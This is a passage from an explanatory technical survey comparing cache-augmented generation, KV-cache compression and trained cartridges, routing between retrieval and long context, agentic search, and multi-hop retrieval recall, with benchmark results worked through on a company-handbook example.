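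However, BM25 with three passages took only 0.67 seconds on the large collection, less than a third of CAG's time. Dense retrieval with three passages was also faster than CAG on the medium and large collections. The first version had said that CAG was faster than RAG because it skips the search, but its timing table didn't include any retrieval system. Searching 64 documents takes very little time, less than attending to 85,000 tokens. Here $c$ was larger than $r$, so CAG would have taken more total time no matter how many questions were asked.

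The experiment's conditions also strongly favored preloading. The largest collection would fill some 210 pages and took up two thirds of the model's window, so every collection tested was small enough to load. The documents never changed, and as many as 1,392 questions shared one cache. Every question came from a loaded document, so the model never had to recognize that an answer was missing. Small collections also make retrieval easier, but only preloading depends on them.

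Chan and colleagues claim less than their paper's title implies. They recommend CAG for collections "of a limited and manageable size", and they suggest that a system could preload a basic set of documents and use retrieval for unusual questions.

### Memory

Corallo, Weller and colleagues (2026) independently timed CAG in *CACHENOTES* with the same Llama model and got a different ranking. They measured time to first token and peak memory on one H100, a much newer chip than the ones the Taiwanese team used.

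| | 16,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, not cached | 1.03 s, 17.9 GB | 15.88 s, 31.6 GB |
| CAG | 0.17 s, 17.9 GB | 0.28 s, 31.6 GB |
| RAG | 0.61 s, 17.0 GB | 0.61 s, 17.0 GB |

CAG was faster than RAG at both lengths. The two results are compatible. The retrieval system in this test gave the model up to 8,000 tokens of text for each question, which is much more to process than three passages. Time to first token also excludes the rest of the answer, where a long cache slows every token. If we use these times in the formula, CAG at 128,000 tokens starts to save time after about 48 questions, since $15.88 / (0.61 - 0.28) \approx 48$.

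The memory column shows the main objection to CAG. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with eight sets of keys and values in each, and every key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers. The cache for one token therefore takes up

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

The first 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. For the handbook's 60,000 tokens this comes to nearly 8 gigabytes, while the text itself would take perhaps a third of a megabyte. *CoinRAG* (2026) calls the effect of caching a whole collection "severe memory bloat". It uses the name CAG more loosely, for storing the caches of separate chunks that a retriever then picks from.

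If all employees ask about one handbook, they can share one copy of the cache, but a hospital that wants a separate cache for every patient can fit only a few on the chip at a time. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced 77 times fewer tokens per second on one H100 chip when each context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

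### Training a smaller cache

Deleting the keys and values that get little attention shrinks the cache, but Eyuboglu and colleagues found that existing methods of this kind lost quality even at half the original size. The team instead tried training a small cache, which they call a cartridge.

A cartridge has the same form as an ordinary KV cache but far fewer positions, for example 2,000 for a text of 100,000 tokens. Its keys and values start as the real ones for the beginning of the text. Training then adjusts them, so they no longer correspond to particular words. The model's parameters stay fixed during this training.

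The simplest way to train a cartridge is to have the model predict the text itself, one token at a time. A cartridge trained this way let the model recite the text nearly perfectly with 107 times less memory than a full cache, but the model did badly on other tasks, such as drawing conclusions from the text.

So the team had the model write its own training material. The software shows the model a stretch of 512 to 4,096 tokens, with a general instruction such as asking a question about it or summarizing it. The model writes a request and then answers it. In training, the model with the cartridge has to imitate the same model with the actual stretch of text in its prompt:

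$$\min_Z \sum_{(x,\,\tilde{c})} \sum_i D_{KL}\big(F(\cdot \mid \tilde{c},\, x_{<i}) \,\big\|\, F_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

Here $Z$ is the cartridge, $\tilde{c}$ is the stretch of text, $x$ is the conversation about it, and $x_{<i}$ is the part of $x$ before token $i$. $F$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and $F_Z$ gives them when the model uses the cartridge. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical. Training the cartridge therefore uses the model's probabilities for all the likely next tokens, not just the token it produced.

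On average across the team's tests, cartridges matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory, which would shrink the handbook's 8 gigabytes to about 0.2. The memory reduction ranged from about 10 times for patient records to 100 times for questions about research papers. The chip could also produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second on average.

With cartridges, the collection also doesn't always have to fit in the model's context window. In one test, a model had to translate Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a textbook of 484,000 tokens. The model's window was only 128,000 tokens, but the researchers could make a cartridge of the whole book because training uses only short stretches of text. On a 100-point scale of character overlap, the model scored 11 points higher with the cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book, and as well as it did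 with a 60,000-token selection hand-picked for the task.

Training one cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight H100s, compared with seconds for an ordinary prefill. That may be fine for a textbook, but it is harder to justify for a handbook that changes every week.

### Compressing without training

In *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) get most of the saving without training. Their method, developed at MIT, first has the model repeat the text and records the queries it uses, as examples of the queries that later questions might produce. It then keeps a small subset of the original keys, typically the ones that get the most attention from the recorded queries.

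Deleting the rest would cause a subtler problem as well. With 98% of its keys gone, the document would get too small a share of the attention compared with the question. The method therefore gives each remaining key a weight $w_j$, chosen so that for each recorded query $q$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(q \cdot k_j) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j \exp(q \cdot k'_j)$$

where $k_j$ are the $T$ original keys and $k'_j$ are the $t$ that remain. A weight of 50 means that one key stands in for about 50. Finally, the method computes new values for the remaining keys, so that the output of attention stays as close as possible to the original. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly.

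For 60,000 tokens of patient records, the same length as the example handbook, the stages of the quickest variant take about 15 seconds in total on one chip. The most thorough variant takes about 12 minutes. In a different test, *ARC-KV* (2026) has since cut a thorough variant's time from 960 seconds to 37 while keeping a tenth of the cache and slightly improving accuracy.

The method is surprisingly accurate even when it shrinks the cache a hundredfold. Zweiger and colleagues tested it on 47 long documents, using questions that a small Qwen model could answer with the text but not without it. In a fresh run, the model scored 72.3% with the full cache and 61.7% with one hundredth of it. No rival method scored above 19.2% at that size, and the model scored 17.0% with no document. Trained cartridges were still more accurate on patient records at the same compression, so the extra computing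 does improve accuracy there.

Corallo and colleagues choose what to keep by having the model write a "cheat sheet" for a described task, then keeping the parts of the collection that the cheat sheet attends to most. With the cache shrunk to a twentieth of its size, this method beat RAG by more than 8 points on question answering. But both methods had to fit the same token budget, which left RAG with two chunks of 256 tokens for documents of about 10,000 tokens. An operator could send more chunks, and the advantage shrank as the budget grew.

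Their test on an invented collection of people and projects is more informative. RAG did better when one chunk held the answer. The compressed cache did better when the answer had to combine several chunks, and RAG's score fell by about 15 points as the number of links between people and projects grew. This fits the original argument for preloading. Compression blurs details, but if a retriever misses one of the necessary chunks, the model can't answer correctly.

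### One cache for each document

If a single trained cache covers a large collection, changing one document means retraining the whole cache. An alternative is to train a separate cache, or cartridge, for each document. Hardalov and colleagues at Amazon tried this with collections of up to 496 documents. The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed when it had only the cartridge for the right document.

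| | Patient records | Company reports with tables | IT support notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5% | 2.9% | 21.1% |
| Full text | 87.4% | 66.8% | 74.7% |
| Cartridge, 2 times smaller | 81.1% | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| Cartridge, 20 times smaller | 78.9% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Cartridge, 100 times smaller | 77.3% | 23.0% | 74.7% |

The support notes lost nothing, while the financial tables lost most of their value. This makes sense, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of a sentence but can't guess a missing sales figure from the rest of a table. A list of leave allowances by grade and years of service would probably lose value for the same reason.

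Combining cartridges was difficult. Eyuboglu and colleagues got good results joining separately trained cartridges two at a time. But when Hardalov and colleagues loaded all 20 patients' cartridges together, accuracy fell to 26.0% on questions with five choices, where guessing gives 20%. Training the cartridges together, with irrelevant ones present in some of the examples, brought accuracy back to 77.8%, well above the 65.5% the model scored with ten patients' records as plain text.

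With hundreds of documents, loading every cartridge was no longer practical, so the team chose among them with a retriever, the component that preloading was supposed to remove. Retrieval is easier here because one matching chunk is enough to bring in the whole document, including any exceptions stated elsewhere in it. On patient records, the retrieved cartridges matched the best result from ordinary retrieved text with about a quarter of the tokens. On IT support notes, ordinary text did slightly better, with 73.2% against 71.0%, perhaps because those answers depend on exact wording. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes avoiding the combination problem by having the model read many caches separately and then merging the answers.

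### Questions the document doesn't cover

People also ask a chatbot about things that aren't in its documents. An ordinary KV cache handles this reasonably well, because attention can give irrelevant text very little weight. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) found that cartridges handle it worse. With an unrelated cartridge loaded, small Qwen and Gemma models got more general-knowledge questions wrong and followed instructions less reliably. They sometimes attributed an answer to an unrelated document. They also often answered as though the document contained evidence that wasn't there, instead of abstaining, which is a serious fault in a system meant to keep answers tied to a source.

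The cause seems to be the training material, since every example is about the document. The Apple team found that replacing 1% of it with general requests helped considerably, and they settled on 5%. Their other remedy is a small program that compares each question with the training questions and removes the cartridge if none are similar. It kept the cartridge for over 90% of relevant questions and removed it for over 90% of the others. But when it wrongly removes the cartridge, the model has to answer without any of the document, which is worse than losing one chunk.

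## The case for combining retrieval with long context

The Apple team's program decides for each question whether to keep or remove a cartridge. Some researchers think systems should choose between retrieval and preloading the same way. An operator can keep both an index and the full text and let the system pick one when a question arrives, which engineers call routing.

The main argument for routing is that the two methods fail on different questions. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on long stretches of irrelevant text with one hidden sentence, such as "the passkey is 123456". When they asked for the passkey, the model answered 80.3% of questions correctly from retrieved chunks and 65.3% from the full text. When they asked for the "special token" hidden in the text instead, accuracy was 4.6% with retrieval and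 69.3% with the full text. The test is artificial, but it shows that the better method can depend on how a question is worded, even when the documents are the same.

Routing is only worthwhile if the system can identify with little computation which questions need the full text. If it often misclassifies them, the operator would do better to use one method for every question.

### Trying the retrieved passages first

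Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, proposed a method called Self-Route. A retriever splits the text into chunks of 300 words and gives the model the top five. The prompt tells the model to answer from those chunks or, if they don't contain the answer, to write "unanswerable". The system returns the model's answer unless it is "unanswerable", in which case the system sends the full text and the model tries again.

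The team expected this to work because the two methods often agreed. On 63% of questions, the model gave exactly the same answer from the chunks as from the full text. Some of those shared answers were wrong, and routing can't correct them, so it can improve at most the other 37%.

Suppose the full text has $N$ tokens, the retrieved chunks have $m$, and the model answers a share $a$ of questions from the chunks. Self-Route then uses, on average,

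$$m + (1-a)N$$

tokens per question. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 77% of questions from the chunks. At that rate, with the 60,000-token handbook and 1,500 tokens of chunks, the average is $1{,}500 + 0.23 \times 60{,}000 = 15{,}300$ tokens, about a quarter of the full text. GPT-4o wrote "unanswerable" more often and answered only 57% from the chunks, which would raise the average to 27,300.

The measured savings were smaller than that. Li and colleagues report a cost reduction of 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 39% for GPT-4o. Their token counts, averaged over all nine sets of questions, imply 62% for Gemini. Many of the test documents were short. One set used research papers of about 3,600 words, so five chunks made up more than 40% of a paper. Raising k to 50 eliminated the saving on the seven sets with shorter documents. The model read nearly the whole text as chunks, then sometimes read all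 of it again, and used 3% more tokens than if it had started with the full text.

With Self-Route, GPT-4o's average score was 48.9, about the same as its 48.7 with the full text, while Gemini's fell from 49.7 to 46.4. Gemini answered from the retrieved chunks more often than GPT-4o did, which saved more tokens but also produced more poor answers.

These savings are also calculated as if every token cost the same. Providers charge less for cached tokens, so an operator who already has the handbook cached would save less by leaving it out of the prompt.

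### When the model misjudges its passages

Self-Route depends on the model detecting when its chunks are insufficient, so it can recover from obvious gaps in the retrieved text but may miss subtler ones. In the handbook example, the top five chunks give the limit on unused leave but not the exception for part-time staff. They seem to answer the question completely, so the model answers from them instead of writing "unanswerable", and the system never loads the full text.

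In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in practice. One question asked why a girl in a novel repeatedly thinks her father will "kill" her brother. Working from retrieved chunks, the model answered that the brother had been expelled from school, but it left out his earlier expulsion and the family's high expectations of him. It mentioned both when it had the full text.

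The opposite mistake, declining to answer when the retrieved chunks are sufficient, wastes money. In another example, the chunks stated that darkness fell at five minutes before seven, but the model wrote "unanswerable" when asked for the time. It also sometimes treats a question as unanswerable when the correct answer is that the document doesn't discuss the topic. When asked whether a paper covered language tasks, it could have answered "no" from the abstract, which showed that the paper covered only images and medical data. Self-Route instead sent the question to the full text, which led to the same answer.

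Questions that the document can't answer use especially many tokens, because the model correctly marks the chunks as unhelpful and the system then loads the whole document. In a separate test with documents of about 32,000 tokens, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* that Self-Route used 95% as many tokens as the full text on such questions when small open models were answering.

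### Choosing before retrieving

Chen and colleagues' alternative, Pre-Route, chooses between retrieval and long context before any search. A routing model receives the question, the document's length, type, title and opening lines, and some details about the retriever and the answering model. It then works through a fixed list of considerations, such as whether the answer is probably in one place and whether the document fits in the context window. If the two methods seem equally good, it must choose retrieval.

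The team tested this on LaRA, a set of questions about novels, company reports and research papers. For each question, they defined the ideal route as the full text if it gave a better answer and retrieval otherwise. The table shows the results with Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answering without extended reasoning. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 4.

| | Average grade | Questions sent to full text | Matched the ideal route |
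|---|---|---|---|
| Always full text | 3.46 | 100% | 34% |
| Always retrieval | 3.32 | 0% | 66% |
| Self-Route | 3.39 | 41% | 56% |
| Pre-Route | 3.47 | 29% | 72% |

Pre-Route's answers were as good as those produced from the full text, though it used the full text for fewer than a third of the questions. Self-Route chose the ideal route less often than a system that always retrieved, partly because ties counted in favour of retrieval. When the same Qwen model reasoned at length before answering, Pre-Route scored 3.43, below the 3.51 for the full text.

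Most of the improvement over Self-Route came from avoiding unnecessary reading. In a breakdown by question type, which used a smaller router, the share of ideal choices rose from 22% to 75% on questions the document couldn't answer and from 69% to 88% on simple lookups. It fell from 64% to 62% on questions that required comparing different parts of a document. So Pre-Route is much better at recognizing easy questions, but the evidence that it is better at recognizing hard ones is weak. It would probably treat the question about unused leave as a simple lookup and send it to retrieval, where the system would miss the exception again.

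Routing costs little. At the prices Chen and colleagues used, the large routing model cost $1.07 per thousand questions, while processing 100,000 tokens once for each question would cost about $28 per thousand. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate the large router's successful decisions, which cut the routing cost to $0.16 per thousand questions with little or no loss of quality.

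On a second test, the multiple-choice questions of LongBench-v2, the gains were mostly in efficiency. With the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, Pre-Route and Self-Route both answered 50% of questions correctly, but Pre-Route used the full text for 38% of questions and Self-Route for 47%. Always using the full text gave 52% accuracy.

### The collection matters too

A router can also choose among several kinds of retrieval. *RAGRouter-Bench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,727 questions about Wikipedia articles, stories, legal documents and medical textbooks. The options included ordinary chunk retrieval and graph retrieval, in which software extracts names and relationships from the text, then follows the links between them. Other options combined the two, searched repeatedly, or skipped retrieval, but none loaded the full text.

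The best method depended heavily on the collection, even for the same type of question. On factual questions about the Wikipedia articles, DeepSeek-V3 answered 90.2% correctly with graph retrieval and 11.1% with ordinary chunks. On factual questions about the stories, ordinary chunks did better, with 83.7% against 70.7%. A router that uses only the question therefore lacks important information about the collection. On the Wikipedia collection, adding measurements of the collection raised the routers' average accuracy from 26.4% to 35.8%.

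The overall gains from routing were modest. The best router led to correct answers on 43.7% of questions, compared with 39.1% for choosing at random. A perfect router would have reached 60.8%. With the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the best router beat random choice by less than a percentage point.

The team also compared the router with a "best-fixed" method, the one that most often gave the best answer to a question. It scored 39.3%, but other fixed methods did better on average. Always combining chunk and graph retrieval beat the router on three of the four collections. On the legal documents, it scored 36.1% against the router's 33.0%, but used about 230,000 tokens per question, compared with the router's 58,600.

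### Learning how much to retrieve

Routing between five chunks and the whole document leaves out every amount in between. Shim and colleagues trained a system called LDAR to choose how much text to include. Their premise was that extra passages can mislead a model even when they are relevant. In their examples, passages that each led to the right answer alone sometimes led to a wrong answer together.

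LDAR is a small neural network that receives only the similarity scores between the question and the chunks and picks a continuous band of the ranked list. With the handbook's 200 chunks, a band from 0.85 to 1 would give the model roughly the top 30. A band from 0.85 to 0.95 would skip the ten best matches and supply the next 20 or so, which could help if the closest matches were misleading.

In training, the network tries different bands and gets a reward of 1 when the language model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. If $s$ is the list of similarity scores, $R$ the selected chunks, $q$ the question and $y$ the correct answer, the aim is

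$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(q, R, y)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and $r$ is the reward. The language model and the embedding model stay fixed. The band keeps the task manageable, because a network that decided on each of 200 chunks separately would face $2^{200}$ possible selections. When the team tried separate decisions, the network ended up retrieving nearly everything.

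The next table gives average results on LaRA documents of about 128,000 tokens. The open models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the proprietary ones were two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

| | Five open models | Four proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 43.7% | 70.0% |
| Top five chunks, reordered | 54.7% | 64.4% |
| Self-Route | 49.7% | 62.4% |
| LDAR | 61.6% | 76.2% |
| LDAR's tokens, as a share of the full text | 25% | 52% |

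LDAR gave the stronger models about twice as much text, although nobody had programmed it to. This suggests that the right amount of text depends on the model as well as the question, and that an operator who switches models may have to retrain LDAR.

LDAR did worse on questions that the document couldn't answer. The proprietary models correctly declined to answer 74.1% of these with five chunks, 65.9% with LDAR and 58.4% with the full text. More text gives a model more material that looks like an answer. The team left these questions out of training because LDAR would have learned to make the model refuse by retrieving nothing or only irrelevant text.

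Halving the number of tokens also doesn't necessarily halve the cost. LDAR selects different chunks for each question, so the model can't reuse an ordinary cache of the full document. For the handbook, it might have to process 30,000 tokens from scratch each time, which caching the whole handbook would avoid.

### Letting the model search

Choosing the right amount of text doesn't help much if the system can't write a good query until it has read some of the text. Li and colleagues found that this was a common reason for "unanswerable" responses to multi-hop questions. To find the nationality of a song's performer, for example, a system first has to identify the performer. A single search using the original question may return the song's page but miss the performer's.

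Agentic search deals with this by having the model direct the search. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes it as splitting a question into smaller ones and alternating between reasoning and retrieval. The model writes a query, and software runs it and adds the results to the model's context. The model then searches again or answers. Agentic search is a third way to supply text because the selection changes as the model reads.

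Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe a system of this kind built at Microsoft. The model has four tools:

- "Search" looks through the whole collection and returns short extracts. The model can send up to five versions of a query at once.
- "Find" looks for particular words inside one document.
- "Open" shows up to 1,800 lines of a document, starting wherever the model chooses.
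- "Summarize" records the findings so far and removes text the model no longer needs. The system forces this step when the context reaches 128,000 tokens.

The loop ends when the model writes an answer, or after 15 rounds, when the system makes it answer with what it has. In the handbook example, the model might search for unused leave, find the five-day limit, and then use "find" to check the handbook for "part-time". The second search could turn up the exception, but a model that treated "five days" as a complete answer would stop before running it, as in Self-Route.

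Each round requires another call to the model, and each call normally includes everything from the earlier rounds. If the first prompt has $b$ tokens and each round adds $g$, then $n$ calls take in

$$nb + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With a first prompt of 1,000 tokens and 3,000 more from each round, five calls take in 35,000 tokens, although the model has seen only 13,000 different ones. Caching can make the repeated tokens cheaper, but the total still grows quickly with the number of rounds.

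### Does searching repeatedly help?

In 2026 tests, an agentic system did much better than a single search on difficult questions. Suresh and colleagues used BRIGHT, a test in which the useful documents often share few words with the question, and measured how well each system's top-ranked document matched the documents needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.6% with the agentic system, while a single search scored 8.4%.

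This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the single search used Microsoft's internal search engine, which sacrifices some quality for speed. The best embedding model scored 27.8% with one search, so the gain over that score is still nearly 22 points.

The gains also carried over to answers. On 200 customer-support questions, GPT-5 mini scored 0.96 for factual accuracy with agentic search and 0.85 with the best single-pass retriever. On 150 questions about company filings, it answered 92% correctly, close to the 94% it reached when the team gave it the right pages.

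Those filings averaged about 116,000 tokens each, and the system used 114,800 tokens per question. Each question concerned only one filing, so finding the right filing and loading all of it would have taken about as many tokens. The comparison doesn't include such a system, so it isn't clear that the repeated searching was necessary.

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain at a much higher price. The NVIDIA team compared agentic and single searches using the same embedding models. They scored each search by nDCG@10, which is out of 100 here and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Agentic search with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the score from 64.4 to 69.2 on business documents and from 38.3 to 50.8 on the BRIGHT benchmark. The team measured only how well documents were ranked, so the results don't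 show how many more answers would be right.

On the business documents, a single search took 0.67 seconds, while agentic search took 107 seconds and used about 764,000 input tokens. That token count is nearly 13 times the length of the example handbook, so for a collection of that size, agentic search would make the model process far more text than preloading. Agentic search makes more sense for a collection that doesn't fit in the context window, or for questions that a single search handles badly.

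Agentic search can also partly compensate for a weak retriever, because the model can try different words if the first query misses. On the business documents, a small embedding model scored 8.5 points lower than a large one in single searches, but only 4.0 points lower when gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, ran the search.

### How coding agents combine the methods

Coding agents, which are programs that let a model read and edit a software project, combine preloading with agentic search. Anthropic's Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md, which usually contains project instructions, at the start of a session. It finds other files as needed, using "glob" to match file names and "grep" to match exact text. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a summary of Anthropic's guidance, says that searching during the task avoids relying on an out-of-date index but is slower than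 using an index prepared in advance.

*Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes comparing Anthropic's guidance with industry practice, describes a way to combine the two approaches. Claude Code preloads short descriptions of "skills", which are instructions for particular tasks, and loads a skill's full text only when the task calls for it. The model's context therefore lists the available skills without including the full text of each.

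In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) found that searching for exact text with grep worked well inside a search loop. They asked 116 questions about long conversation histories, using Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and their own system, Chronos. When the search results went straight into the model's context, grep beat embedding search in every pairing of model and system. The margin was small in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, where grep scored 76.7% and embedding search 75.0%. Every Chronos run began with 15 passages from an embedding search, so its grep results don't reflect grep alone.

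The software around the model sometimes mattered more than the search method. The same Opus model scored 93.1% with grep in Chronos, 16 points more than in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 in Codex also scored 93.1%, but fell to 55.2% when the software saved search results to a file that the model had to open. Sen and colleagues compared search methods within these agent loops, so their figures don't show how much the loop itself helped.

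### Preloading a stable core

The same combination could work for a company. The operator would preload the 60,000-token handbook, which everyone asks about and rarely changes, and retrieve from the 40-million-token archive. The prompt would start with the handbook, followed by any retrieved chunks and then the question. In this order, the handbook's cache stays valid whatever the retriever returns. With five chunks of 300 tokens, the model would process only 1,500 new tokens plus the question.

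Chan and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* suggests that mixed approaches may suit fields such as law and finance, where the material changes less often. None of the experiments above compared a preloaded core with retrieval alone, so it is still uncertain how much the core improves answers.

If the handbook were too long to preload in full, the operator would have to choose which parts to keep in the core. Definitions and exceptions, such as the one for part-time staff, may be more important to include than frequently used pages, because keeping them in the context gives the model a chance to apply them to every question.

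## Does retrieval find all the text an answer needs?

Preloading a core of definitions and exceptions would help with some questions, but the system would still depend on search for everything in the archive. Recent tests suggest that retrievers usually find at least one relevant passage. When an answer needs several, a single search often misses some of them.

### Why similar text isn't always the needed text

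A retriever scores each chunk by how closely it resembles the question. This works well when one passage contains the answer in similar words. It works less well for "Which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai?", a test question from Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. In their test text, one sentence says that a firm called Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai, and another describes the firm's new wearable, FitBand, without mentioning Mumbai. In a collection full of gadget launches, the second sentence would resemble the question no more closely than the others, unless the system already had the company's name to search for.

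Splitting documents into chunks can also separate a passage from the title, author or date that identifies it. Suppose a company keeps its handbooks for 2024, 2025 and 2026 in one collection. If their paragraphs on unused leave are almost identical and the year appears only on the cover, a search for the 2026 rule cannot distinguish the right one.

The similarity score also depends on details irrelevant to the question. When Banerjee's team changed a character's name in a sentence about a vegan, the sentence's similarity to the question changed. Removing the word "he" raised the score slightly for most names.

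In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, Li and colleagues examined questions that a model had marked "unanswerable" after reading the retrieved chunks. They found four common reasons:

- **The question has several steps.** "Where does the director of film Wine Of Morning work at?" requires the director's name first.
- **The question is general.** "What did the group think about Dave leaving?" could concern several people with different opinions, so no single passage is an obvious match.
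- **The question is long and complex.** One asked for a football team's home stadium, but identified the team only by its coach and its victory over the Huskies at the Alamo Bowl.
- **The question is implicit.** "What caused the shadow behind Koerber's ship?" is hard because the story doesn't mention the shadow at the point where it reveals the cause.

The team then had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort the "unanswerable" cases from seven question sets. Multi-step questions caused most of the failures on Wikipedia articles, while implicit questions caused most of those on long stories and general questions caused most of those on meeting transcripts. These counts leave out cases where the chunks looked sufficient but the model answered wrongly, so they may understate how often retrieval fails.

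### Finding one fact and finding all of them

Banerjee and colleagues measured how often retrieval returns everything a question needs. They used MultiHop-RAG, a collection of 609 news articles with 2,255 answerable questions, each needing two to four facts from different articles. The retriever used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large embedding model to search 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens.

| Chunks retrieved | Questions with at least one needed fact | Questions with all needed facts |
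|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

With ten chunks, the retriever found something useful for 82% of questions but the full evidence for only 19%. For questions that required an inference from several facts, it found the full evidence 8% of the time.

Much of this difference is simple arithmetic. If a retriever finds each fact with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chances with $m$ facts are

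$$P(\text{all}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^m$$

A retriever that finds each fact independently half the time will find both of two facts for 25% of questions and at least one for 75%. With three facts, it will find all of them for 12.5% and at least one for 87.5%. The measured rates, 19% for all facts and 82% for at least one, lie between these, so a retriever can score well on single facts and still fail most multi-hop questions.

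The team then tested three models on a sample of 50 questions. With ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. With full articles, they scored 86%, 82% and 78%.

Banerjee and colleagues point out that this comparison favored the full-text condition. For each question, that condition supplied every article that contained a needed fact plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all, so the model was guaranteed to have the evidence. The retriever had to find it among all 609 articles. An operator couldn't have preloaded all of those, because they total 1.2 million tokens and wouldn't fit in a million-token window. The 26-point gap for GPT-5 therefore measures how much its score drops when the right articles have to be found, not how much better preloading would be.

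Retrieving 200 chunks, nearly as much text as the full articles, supplied all the facts needed for 90% of the 50 questions. GPT-5's score rose to 76%, still ten points lower than with the full articles. That gap is five answers, so it could be partly chance. On a larger sample of 200 questions, three open models also scored lower with ten chunks than with the full articles. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 52.5% with ten chunks and 88.5% with the full articles.

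GPT-5's 60% is surprisingly high, given that ten chunks held all the facts for only 28% of the 50 questions. It may have guessed some answers, remembered others from training, or found the same fact in an unlabelled passage. Missing evidence limits how many answers a model can support, but some unsupported answers will still be right.

### A matched test on research papers

The team's second test gave both methods the same documents. The researchers adapted QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing. For each question, they grouped the right paper with ten others and rewrote the question to identify the paper as a colleague might, by an author's surname or two or three words of the title. The model got either all 11 papers or the three paragraphs that best matched the question. A second version of retrieval also supplied titles and abstracts and put the paragraphs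 back in their original order.

GPT-5 graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives average grades on the 38 questions that the papers could answer.

| | All 11 papers | Better version of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.539 |

The full text scored higher than retrieval with every model, by 0.05 to 0.13. These differences are small, and so is the test. With GPT-5, the full text gave two more correct answers out of 38. The full text also led, by 0.07 to 0.24, when the team repeated the test on 150 answerable questions with three open models. Still, the conditions favored the full text, because the 11 papers were usually only about 32,000 characters long, or roughly 8,000 tokens, and retrieval supplied only three paragraphs.

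Many of the points lost with retrieval came from over-refusal, where a model declines to answer a question that the documents do answer. With plain retrieval, the models declined 24 to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13 to 18% when they had all the papers. The search is at fault here, because a model is right to abstain when it is given only irrelevant paragraphs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer more often with plain retrieval than with the full text, which helped on the 12 questions that the papers couldn't answer. It averaged 0.83 on these with plain retrieval and 0.58 with the full text. This advantage made the two methods look about equal when the team averaged over all 50 questions.

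### Putting the title back

Banerjee and colleagues tried restoring the titles that chunks had lost. They used a harder version of the QASPER test, in which the retriever had to search about 281 papers, and added each paper's title to its paragraphs before computing the embeddings. They did not change the text that the answering model read.

The share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. GPT-5's average grade on answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61, and the share of them it declined to answer fell from 27% to 20%. These are large gains for a change that takes few resources. GPT-5 scored 0.76 when it read the 11-paper set, but this comparison is again unequal because the 11 papers always included the right one.

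### How well the models read the full text

The title of Banerjee and colleagues' paper implies that reading is the easy part, and their tests support this for the strongest models on simple tasks. In one test, they hid a pair of sentences like the two about Himalaya Inc. among unrelated facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly at every length up to a million characters (about 240,000 tokens). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters.

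A harder test drew on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the evidence share few words. For example, a long text mentions that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a dish of salted cod. With a text of a million characters, Gemini 3 Flash answered 94% of such questions correctly, GPT-5 88%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 31%. Each model had only 16 trials at each length.

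In all of these tests, the models had to list the lines that supported their answers. On the full MultiHop-RAG articles, this requirement raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82% but lowered the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 75% to 54%. Asking for a few sentences of reasoning as well as the line numbers raised accuracy on the two-step NoLiMa questions by about 12 points on average.

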